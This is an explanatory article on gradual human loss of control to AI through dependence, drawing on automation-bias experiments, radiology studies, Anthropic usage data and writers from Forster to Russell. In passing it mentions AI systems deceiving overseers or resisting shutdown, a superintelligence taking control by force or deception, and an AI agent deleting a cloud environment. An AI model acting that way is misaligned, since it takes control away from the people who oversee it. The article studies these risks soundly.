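# Could gradual dependence on weaker AI assistants cost humans control of a superintelligence?

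## What would it mean to lose control through dependence on AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) assistants are computer programs that answer questions, draft text, write software and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks by themselves. Most people who use one can still judge its work, at least on subjects they know, and can refuse what it offers. Writers on the long-run risks of AI have mostly asked what happens if machines become too capable for anyone to restrain. Another worry is that years of relying on assistants less capable than a skilled person might leave individuals and institutions used to accepting whatever AI produces, and without enough skill to do otherwise. When a far more capable system arrived, nobody would be able or willing to overrule it.

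Superintelligence, in this debate, means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. There is no agreement that any existing system qualifies. A sub-human assistant is an AI tool that is less capable overall than a skilled human. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both strengths and failures in current AI tools. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, let medical researchers do analyses that were impossible before. In an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025, its coding tool Claude Code carried out much of the attack, making requests faster than any human could. But in December 2025 Kiro, an AI agent, inadvertently deleted and rewrote an environment in Amazon's cloud service and, according to the paper, caused an outage of over 13 hours. A few months later the AI director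 of the chipmaker AMD complained that, after an update, Claude needed 80 times the requests and 64 times the output to produce worse work from the same human effort. These incidents are not a controlled comparison, but they show that a tool can be sub-human overall and still do some tasks better than people. AI capabilities have also continued to improve, according to the Australian Department of Industry's summary of the *International AI safety report 2026*, so a tool that was sub-human when someone started using it may no longer be sub-human by the time using it has become a habit.

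Four further terms describe what people do with such tools. Reliance is using an AI's output as a basis for what one believes or does. Dependence is reliance that has become difficult or impossible to withdraw. For example, a traveller who looks up trains on her phone relies on it, and she depends on it once the railway has taken down the printed timetables. Deference is adopting an AI's judgment in place of one's own. Integration is building AI into a person's thinking or body, from wearable assistants that are always on to brain implants. A person who defers could in principle still form a separate view and compare it with the AI's, but with integration it may become hard to tell whether a view came from the person or the AI.

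### What control is

Many authors who discuss losing control of AI never define control, so Chin and colleagues propose a definition. They say a person is in control if they can set goals they could plausibly attain and can achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that somebody wants. By this definition, nobody is in control of winning a fair lottery, because no method wins it reliably, or of the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. The definition also focuses on the person rather than the machine. In one of their examples, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry.

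Control in this sense has four requirements. The first is the ability to set goals and to change them when they fail or stop being worth having. The second is a working control loop, in which someone or something senses the relevant part of the world, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again to find out what changed. The third is what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to counter the disturbances that arise. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a heating system that takes the temperature once a year. The fourth is goal alignment, which means that whoever does part of a job must pursue ends that serve the whole. A delivery company loses control of its parcels when a driver decides to steal them, even though the truck runs and the driver is able to deliver them.

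Chin and colleagues draw a distinction that is important for dependence. Intrinsic variety is what a system can do, effective variety is what it will actually do, and they hold that only effective variety counts towards control. Their example is a powerful heater that its owner has set never to run at full power. Similarly, a city council's legal right to reject a machine's budget would add little to its control if the council were never inclined to use it.

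They also write control as a function. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system for pursuing it, where a system may be a person, a tool, an organisation, or some combination. Then *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes if *g* is plausible and *s* can reliably achieve it, and a person controls *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes for some *s* available to them. One can extend the notation to dependence: a person depends on an AI for *g* when every available *s* for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes includes that AI. A person can therefore depend on an AI for *g* and still control *g*, as long as the AI keeps serving it. But if the person now wants *h* instead, and the AI serves *h* badly or not at all, there may be no available system that can reliably achieve *h*. The person would then have lost control of *h* even though nothing had malfunctioned.

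Delegating a task does not in itself mean losing control of it. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without steering each sheep. Chin and colleagues borrow Di Nucci's idea of a control paradox, in which keeping control of a high-level aim requires giving up control of lower-level details. This gives some support to those who think dependence on AI is nothing new, since nobody in a modern economy controls more than a small part of what keeps them alive. A rough test of control is to change the goal and see whether the outcome follows. A mayor who has never read a line of the budget still controls it if the budget changes to match her priorities when she changes them.

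Some people reject talk of losing control because they think humans never had it. Chin and colleagues discuss two theorists of social systems, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only disturb a political system, never command it. Chin and colleagues answer that the alternatives these critics recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, are themselves an imperfect but meaningful form of control. That seems right as far as it goes, because a government that can usually steer towards what it wants differs from one that cannot, whatever we call the difference.

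This definition lets us distinguish two kinds of loss. People can lose control of an AI system, meaning they can no longer constrain what it does, and most of the AI literature is about this kind. They can also lose control of things they care about, such as the food supply, their friendships or the quality of the services they use. The first may well lead to the second, but the second can also happen alone. For example, courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can sift become less able to reach just verdicts, even though no AI has gained any power over them.

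An AI system might seize control by deceiving its overseers or resisting shutdown, or people might give control away, even without deciding to. Dependence is a way of giving control away. Monitoring a system for deception does little to prevent this kind of loss, because the system is doing exactly what its users ask.

Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control to AI far below the level of superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. An organisation that has bought an expensive AI system to pursue certain goals may be reluctant to change those goals later because replacing the system would cost too much. Decision-makers who use AI tools for long enough may also come to defer to them excessively. Chin and colleagues think this is worst for high-level strategic decisions, where a mistake can take years to discover. They see their account as close to that of Kulveit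 and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. But their definition is so broad that a stolen parcel counts as a loss of control, as does a skid from which the driver recovers, so it is close to trivial that weak AI can cause such losses. It is much less obvious that many small losses would add up to a large one that nobody could reverse.

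### A drift that nobody chooses

The idea of a society handing itself over to a machine is older than the computer. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground while a worldwide Machine feeds, clothes and houses them. Each attendant knows his own job but less and less about his neighbour's, and nobody understands the whole Machine. When the authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface, hardly anyone protests, because few people wanted to go. Then the music develops faults, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bath water begins to stink. People complain at first. The repair committee promises to fix the problems and insists that all complaints go through it, but it repairs nothing, and after a while people stop minding. When the beds fail to appear, the committee has to admit that the repair system is itself broken.

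Forster's story isn't evidence, but it is unusually precise about how people could lose control to a machine that doesn't need to outthink them. The residents lose the ability to leave before they have any reason to want to, and then they no longer sense that anything is wrong. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the sensing part of the loop has failed.

The best-known later statement of the idea is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* after reading it in a preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Readers of Kurzweil's book learn who wrote the passage only when they turn the page. Joy called the attacks murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning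 in this one passage.

Kaczynski thought humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that it had no practical choice but to accept their decisions. He expected neither a voluntary handover of power to the machines nor a seizure of power by them. In his account, as society's problems grow more complex and machines grow more intelligent, people let the machines make more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep everything running are too complex for humans to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Nobody in this sequence makes a mistake, because at each step the machines really do make better decisions.

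Joy asked his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about Kurzweil's forecast that humans would merge with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, and he seemed to Joy to be at peace with the prospect. Kaczynski describes the same process, but in his account, getting used to the changes is how people lose control.

Kaczynski began by supposing machines that do everything better than people. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett dropped that assumption. He thought superintelligence looked like an urban legend, and that alarm about it distracted from a more immediate disaster, in which people abdicate control to "artificial agents that can't think". Each step again makes sense on its own. It would be foolish to do long arithmetic without an available calculator, or to memorise train times that are on one's phone.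 A later step is relying on diagnostic systems that outperform any human doctor, and a doctor who defied one would risk a malpractice suit.

Dennett saw nothing wrong with handing over the drudgery of thought, provided that people do not delude themselves about the machines and somehow keep their own cognitive skills from atrophying. He thought the first condition very hard to meet, since people have over-credited computers with understanding at least since Eliza, an early conversation program. On the second, he pointed to the internet, whose failure he thought could bring society down within days. His medical example suggests a further difficulty, because if overruling the system is malpractice, doctors will get very little practice at it. Dennett supports only part of the larger argument. The danger he feared was clueless machines with authority far beyond their competence, and it did not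 involve a later superintelligence.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who takes superintelligence seriously, uses the word enfeeblement for the loss of skill and autonomy. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he estimated that humans have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and said they did so because they had to. Without that need, the culture that rewards learning might decay very rapidly. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, connected this to control by asking how children who never expect to need a job would become sharp and informed enough to work out what they want AI to do. This threatens people's ability to set goals, even if a machine perfectly serves every goal they state.

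Russell argues that people do not want to be enfeebled in the long run, so a machine that properly served their preferences would sometimes decline to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. He may be right, but effort is tiring, and a company that sold such a machine would have to compete with one whose product always helps.

### The argument in six links

These writers supply the parts of a longer argument, which goes from everyday use of weak assistants to the loss of control of a superintelligence. It has six links:

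Link 1: People follow AI assistants further than the assistants' accuracy warrants.

Link 2: They do so more as they use the assistants more.

Link 3: Their ability to check the assistants, or to do the work without them, fades.

Link 4: The habit carries over to stronger systems, through deference or through integration.

Link 5: Institutions come to rest on AI, until withdrawing it costs too much.

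Link 6: When a superintelligence arrives, nobody can or will overrule it.

An invented case may show how these links fit together. The budget office of a mid-sized city buys an AI assistant to draft its yearly funding recommendations for each department. At first, eight analysts check every line. The assistant catches a lease that the city has been paying twice. But it forecasts snow-clearance overtime poorly because the city has changed how it records overtime, which makes the older figures misleading. An analyst notices the odd forecast but signs off on it, remembering that the assistant was right about the lease (link 1). By the third budget the analysts check only a sample of lines, and by the fifth only the totals (link 2). The woman who built the office's own forecasting spreadsheet retires. Her successors have only edited the assistant's drafts, and when a councillor asks for an independent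 estimate of the pension bill, nobody quite knows how to begin (link 3).

Then the vendor replaces the assistant with a much better system. The office keeps its old sign-off routine without anyone asking whether it suits the new system, and in practice the recommendation becomes the decision. Analysts start wearing earpieces that feed them answers during council hearings, and after a year or so they cannot easily say which answers were their own (link 4). Meanwhile, departments submit their requests in the system's format, auditors work from its files, and the city's lenders expect its forecasts every quarter. Going back to hand-made budgets would take two years, but the law requires a budget every June (link 5).

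Some years later, the councillors are using a superintelligence through the same interface. It recommends closing four branch libraries and spending the money on flood drains. The councillors were elected on a promise to keep the libraries open, and they can legally refuse. But they have no alternative budget and nobody who could write one by June, and few of them would trust their own judgment over that of a system with such a good record (link 6).

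The city in this story has lost control of its budget, although the AI seized nothing. In one sense the city still controls the AI, because the mayor could have it switched off at any time. The council can still use its veto but won't, and what it knows about the city's finances comes through the system it would be overruling. The drains may even be the better choice, but that makes no difference under Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which concerns whether people can set and reach their goals, not whether those goals are good. Someone who cares only about results will be less troubled, at least until the system gets something badly wrong.

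The six links are not equally important to the conclusion. It requires link 6, and it also requires either the habit of deferring (link 4) or the dependence of institutions (link 5) to connect the weak assistants to the strong system. Without that connection, the superintelligence would be just as hard to overrule if nobody had ever used an assistant. Both links are present in the budget office, but either might be enough. A council full of sceptics would still face the June deadline, and even with a spare budget ready, a council might not dare to use it.

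The other links strengthen the argument but are not necessary to it. Trust does not have to be excessive because, as Kaczynski's version shows, people could become dependent on machines that deserved their trust. Reliance also does not have to deepen through use. It could grow because the products improve or because competitors have adopted them, as may be happening in the companies that build AI, where developers hand over a growing share of their own work. Loss of skill makes it harder to stop using AI and to spot its errors, but an office that kept all its skills could still be unable to stop if every organization it deals with had rebuilt its procedures around AI.

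This affects how probable the conclusion can be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others. An argument that needed all six links would hold with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. One that needs link 6 and at least one of links 4 and 5 would hold with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.2²), or about 77 per cent. In reality the links are surely not independent, since an office that has lost its skills is also more likely to find withdrawal too expensive. But because the argument does not need every link, showing that people do not trust assistants too much, for example, would weaken it less than one might think.

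Link 6 is a better target for criticism, because it assumes that the earlier dependence makes the difference. If a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre even vigilant and highly skilled humans, it could take control by force or deception whether or not they had come to depend on weaker AI. And if AI goes from weak assistants to superintelligence within a few years, people may not have time to lose their skills, or institutions to reorganise themselves around the weaker tools. The argument therefore applies to a middle range of futures, in which change is slow enough for dependence to form and people could still have overruled the system if they had kept the means and the will. Nobody knows how wide that range is. The Australian Department of Industry lists a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration in AI as all possible between now and 2030.

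## Do people follow AI advice when it is wrong?

The analyst in the invented budget office thought the snow-clearance forecast looked odd but signed it off because the assistant had been right about the lease. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead to two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. The analyst made an error of commission, which is acting on bad advice despite having contradictory information. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alarm. The office would make one if nobody looked into a rise in pension costs because the assistant hadn't flagged it.

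Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when someone gives a task to a tool but still directs the reasoning, which is not in itself a bias. An analyst offloads if she has the assistant add up ten years of overtime and then asks whether the total makes sense, given that the city changed its records. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast this with cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny. They see surrender as a broader disposition to stop deliberating, whereas automation bias concerns specific errors. When the AI is right, it is hard to tell from someone's answer whether they offloaded or surrendered, so researchers plant errors and see who catches them.

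### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. Each participant tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Participants with access to AI had a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. They could consult it freely or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

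In the first experiment, 238 people had a chatbot and 121 did not. Those without it solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when the chatbot was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. These figures include the many puzzles on which they never opened the chat. When they did consult it, they adopted its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected only about one wrong answer in five.

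The chatbot also made people more confident, although about half its answers were wrong. Average confidence was 77.0 out of 100 with it and 65.3 without it. Average accuracy across right and wrong advice rose by only about five percentage points, less than half the rise in confidence. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

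The second experiment, with 485 people, limited some of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71.3 per cent of puzzles when the chatbot was right, but only 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to increase reliance, but here people adopted the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent). When the researchers analysed all three experiments together, they did find more surrender under time pressure, but the estimate had a very wide margin of error.

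The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation would help. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0 per cent. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of it.

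| Puzzles solved (%) | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Payment and feedback also made people better at solving puzzles alone. The motivated group caught more of the chatbot's errors, but because its unaided accuracy was higher, wrong advice still caused a larger drop from that level. Accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points in the motivated group and about 12 in the other group.

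The third experiment always combined payment with feedback, so it doesn't show which mattered. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback but not payment. Their participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for one answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a consistently right model 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the consistently right one 38 per cent, and Jones and colleagues describe the two as equally persuasive. Each question had only two options, and students in a preliminary test got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants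 had little knowledge of their own to check the model against.

### What the 80 per cent figure means

Shaw and Nave found that people followed wrong AI advice 79.8 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 73.2 per cent of the time across all three, which is why some accounts of their work say about 80 per cent and others say 73 per cent. The pooled figure includes participants who got payment and feedback and were better at spotting errors. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong advice and answered correctly 19.7 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1 per cent of the time.

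Both figures are percentages of the times someone opened the chat and got a wrong answer, not percentages of people. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on 52.8 per cent of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so they adopted its error on about 42 per cent of all those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

The figures also overstate how many errors the chatbot caused, because people tend to give the same wrong answers without it. Participants in the first experiment got about 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong without a chatbot and at least 80 per cent wrong after consulting a faulty one. If the people who opened the chat would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, the chatbot added about 26 percentage points of error, which is a large effect but only about a third of the headline figure.

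Shaw and Nave may also have counted some independent mistakes as surrender. They recorded surrender whenever a participant adopted the chatbot's wrong answer, and offloading whenever a participant rejected it and solved the puzzle. Someone who thought hard but reached the same wrong answer as the chatbot would therefore count as having surrendered. People who trusted AI more adopted more wrong answers, which supports the idea that some participants stopped checking. People who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence adopted fewer, but this result is more ambiguous, since they may be better at seeing through this kind of puzzle.

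Because the experiments randomly varied whether the chatbot was right, they give good evidence that wrong advice can make people do worse than they would have done alone. They don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory. Participants could lose at most 20 cents and a lottery ticket on a puzzle, they didn't have to justify their answers to a patient or an employer, and the chatbot was wrong about half the time, probably far more often than an ordinary one would be on short puzzles like these. Higher stakes might make people more careful, as payment and feedback apparently did. But the feedback that helped participants in both sets of experiments comes late or never for many real decisions. Anyone can check the price of the ball by adding two numbers, whereas a pension forecast may take weeks to check and years to prove wrong.

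### Doctors and planted errors

Professionals have skills that the puzzle-solvers lacked, which might help them resist bad advice in their own field. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggested category was correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

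Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent, and for very experienced ones, 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

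The radiologists never read the mammograms without AI suggestions, a limitation that the trade magazine *Diagnostic Imaging* mentions in its account of the study. Some of the gap between 80 and 20 per cent may therefore come from right suggestions improving their performance rather than wrong ones harming it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate how large the effect is in routine screening.

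Two smaller studies did compare readings with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in brain scans. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable without its help and 23.3 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable either way. This suggests that expertise protects readers from wrong AI advice more than the mammography result did, although each percentage is based on just 30 readings.

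The other study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, concerned errors of omission. Ten mammography readers interpreted 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less. But when the AI wrongly flagged healthy tissue, they cleared more of the cases correctly than they had alone. Readers can check a false alarm because the AI marks a particular spot, but when it misses a cancer, it gives them nothing to check.

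*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult a language model on the whole diagnosis if they wished. For some of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's suggestions for three cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The training may therefore have helped a good deal, though it did not make the doctors immune to bad advice.

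People may follow wrong AI advice partly for reasons that have little to do with AI. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice harmed doctors' diagnoses to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found that people trusted language-model advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. But the human advisers were other participants, not experts, and only those who happened to be articulate talked as well as the models. It seems likely that people defer to any adviser who sounds like an expert, and that fluent AI models often sound like experts.

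### The case for following the machine

All these experiments test for harm by planting errors, but following a system that is usually right can do more good than harm, even if it sometimes misleads people. The best evidence comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, which Sánchez reviews. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The radiologists may well have followed some bad suggestions, but evidently not enough to cancel the benefit.

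People also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors difficult written cases. Sánchez reports that the 50 doctors had a median score of 76 per cent with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. A doctor who had copied its answers would probably have beaten most colleagues. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later randomized trial found a modest improvement with GPT-4. Other research has found that people sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

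Shaw and Nave's participants also under-used the chatbot. When it was set to be right, they still got 29 per cent of the puzzles wrong, often without having opened the chat. We can use their figures to estimate how accurate the chatbot had to be for people to benefit from it. Let *q* be the share of its answers that are right. If people used it as they did in the first experiment, they would solve 71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*) per cent of the puzzles. When *q* is about 0.36, this equals the 45.8 per cent they solved without the chatbot, so they would have done as well with a chatbot that was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time as with none. The same calculation gives about 0.53 for the group with payment and feedback, who were better at the puzzles.

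This result is slightly artificial, because the chatbot made errors that people were prone to make themselves. An adviser with less familiar errors would have to be right more often. Even so, the result shows why someone who often accepts wrong answers is not necessarily using AI badly. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Philosophers have a general argument for deferring. Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time on some kind of question and you are right 70 per cent of the time. Unless you can tell when it is wrong, sometimes preferring your own answer will lower your accuracy. Some conclude that you should set your own reasons aside and adopt the system's answer, a view known as preemptionism. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks this goes too far. An AI system's strong record may lead people to assume that it has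 already considered everything they know, and it often gives an answer without reasons they can examine. He thinks users should treat its output as weighty evidence to be combined with their own.

In practice, Lange's rule is to defer by default to a system with demonstrated superior reliability, but to withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
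- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He thinks few current systems qualify for default acceptance in the first place, although some narrow medical-imaging tools come close.

Shaw and Nave's chatbot did not meet this standard. It had no demonstrated reliability on the puzzles, and it was right barely more often than people working alone. Participants couldn't have known this at first, and their trust was understandable if they had seen chatbots do well on similar questions. The trust of those who got feedback is harder to defend. After a few puzzles they had direct evidence of recurring errors, which is Lange's second condition, yet across the experiment they still adopted the wrong answer 57.9 per cent of the times they consulted a faulty chatbot.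 Some of these consultations came before they had seen any errors, so we can't tell from this figure exactly how many people ignored the evidence.

The radiologists had a better excuse, since they had just seen ten correct suggestions. But that is a short record, because a system that errs one time in ten would still get ten in a row right about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Lange asks for sustained accuracy and continuing checks. The radiologists were also trained to read the image in front of them. When their own reading clearly contradicted the suggestion, the third condition gave at least the more experienced ones a reason to look again. The doctors who were shown planted language-model errors were in a similar position, and their course on AI should have made them aware that such models can be wrong.

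Lange's conditions are useful only to people who check whether they hold, and checking takes some of the effort that deferring was supposed to save. The budget analyst can notice that a forecast ignores a change in the records only if she knows about the change and thinks about the forecast herself. As a system becomes more reliable, such checks find an error less often. With an assistant that is right 99 times in 100, an analyst who applies Lange's rule carefully will accept nearly the same answers as one who has stopped thinking, and it could take a long time for anyone to tell them apart.

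## Does reliance on AI deepen with use?

Most of the experiments on wrong advice observed people only briefly, so they can't show whether link 2 of the argument is true, that people hand over more of their work after months with an assistant.

Data on use over time can show whether reliance deepens, but they are easy to misread. In the invented budget office, the analysts checked every line of the first budget and only the totals of the fifth. They may have grown to trust the assistant more, believing it was nearly always right. Or they may have trusted it no more than before but checked less for convenience, because redoing sums was tedious with a finished draft in front of them. It is also possible that the most suspicious analysts left and their replacements had never checked much. In that case no individual changed, and the drop in checking is not evidence of growing trust or convenience.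 Trust leads people to defer to the assistant, whereas convenience makes them reluctant to stop using it.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot from mid-December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The team looked for situational disempowerment. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, or her value judgment by pressuring her to put economic growth first although she cares more about wildlife. It could distort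 her actions if she had it write her public comment and submitted a text that misstates her position.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Doctors also have the potential to disempower patients, since they control prescriptions and much of what patients understand about their illness, but this need not cause harm. AI models rated the potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one level, though that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

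Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was less common, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1 per cent of those about software development.

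In some conversations, people had Claude write complete messages to romantic interests, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending. They appeared to send the messages with few changes and came back for the next one. Some regretted it and told Claude things like "it wasn't me". In a rarer pattern, which Sharma and colleagues call authority projection, people treated Claude as a superior. Most often they saw it as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. The classifier was far from perfect at recognising this pattern, since it also flagged conversations in which users demanded that Claude call them master.

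Sharma and colleagues do not consider deference harmful in itself, since children reasonably defer to parents, but it is hard to justify in cases like these. Lange would allow people to defer by default only to a system with a demonstrated record, and no chatbot has such a record for advice on whether to leave a partner.

The study can't show how anyone came to defer this much, because the researchers could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. If severe distortions of reality were spread evenly over all conversations, someone who had three conversations a day would have a better than even chance of at least one within a year. If they are concentrated, a few people have them constantly and most people never do. Within single conversations, most people who delegated their actions did so at a steady level, although in a substantial number of these conversations they handed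 over increasingly important decisions.

Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. People were talking to Claude more about relationships and other high-risk subjects, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released new models at about the same time, but a new model alone would have produced a more sudden change than this rise, which took several months. Users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles. The people who submit ratings may also have changed. For example, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have rated it to complain about them, and personal conversations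 would have made up a larger share of the sample. People who had used Claude for longer may also have become more comfortable asking it for advice. Only this last explanation would support link 2, and the data can't separate it from the others.

Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average, except for those with signs of actual harm to someone's value judgments or actions, such as regret, which they rated well below average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's immediate reactions may be a poor guide to what is good for them, or that there may be "a robust human desire to defer". Models trained to win approval might therefore come to invite more deference. To test this, the researchers had a preference model, which scores replies during training, choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts. Its choices did not much change how common disempowering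 replies were, so this preference model would not have pushed Claude strongly towards inviting deference, or prevented it from doing so.

### Experienced users

Programmers who use coding agents are probably the heaviest users of AI at work. They spend an average of 20 hours a week on Claude Code, according to Anthropic. By default they must approve each of the agent's actions, but they can let it run without asking. New users did this for entire sessions about 20 per cent of the time, and users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so over 40 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

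Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) that this gradual shift suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but that users may simply be changing the default setting to suit themselves as they get to know the product. Approving hundreds of small steps is tedious, so convenience could produce the same shift. Selection probably contributes too. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

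Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise a competent agent, and it means experienced users are still paying attention, but it only works for mistakes that someone notices. Programmers who wait for signs of trouble could have the same weakness as the mammography readers, who often overlooked cancers that the AI had missed.

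In contrast, Anthropic's report *Learning curves* (2026) found that people who had signed up for the company's chatbot, Claude, at least six months earlier were much less likely than other users to hand it a whole task with a simple instruction. They were more likely to work on the task with Claude in several rounds. Their conversations were also successful more often, by about four percentage points after adjusting for the task, the model and the user's country, although Claude itself judged whether they succeeded.

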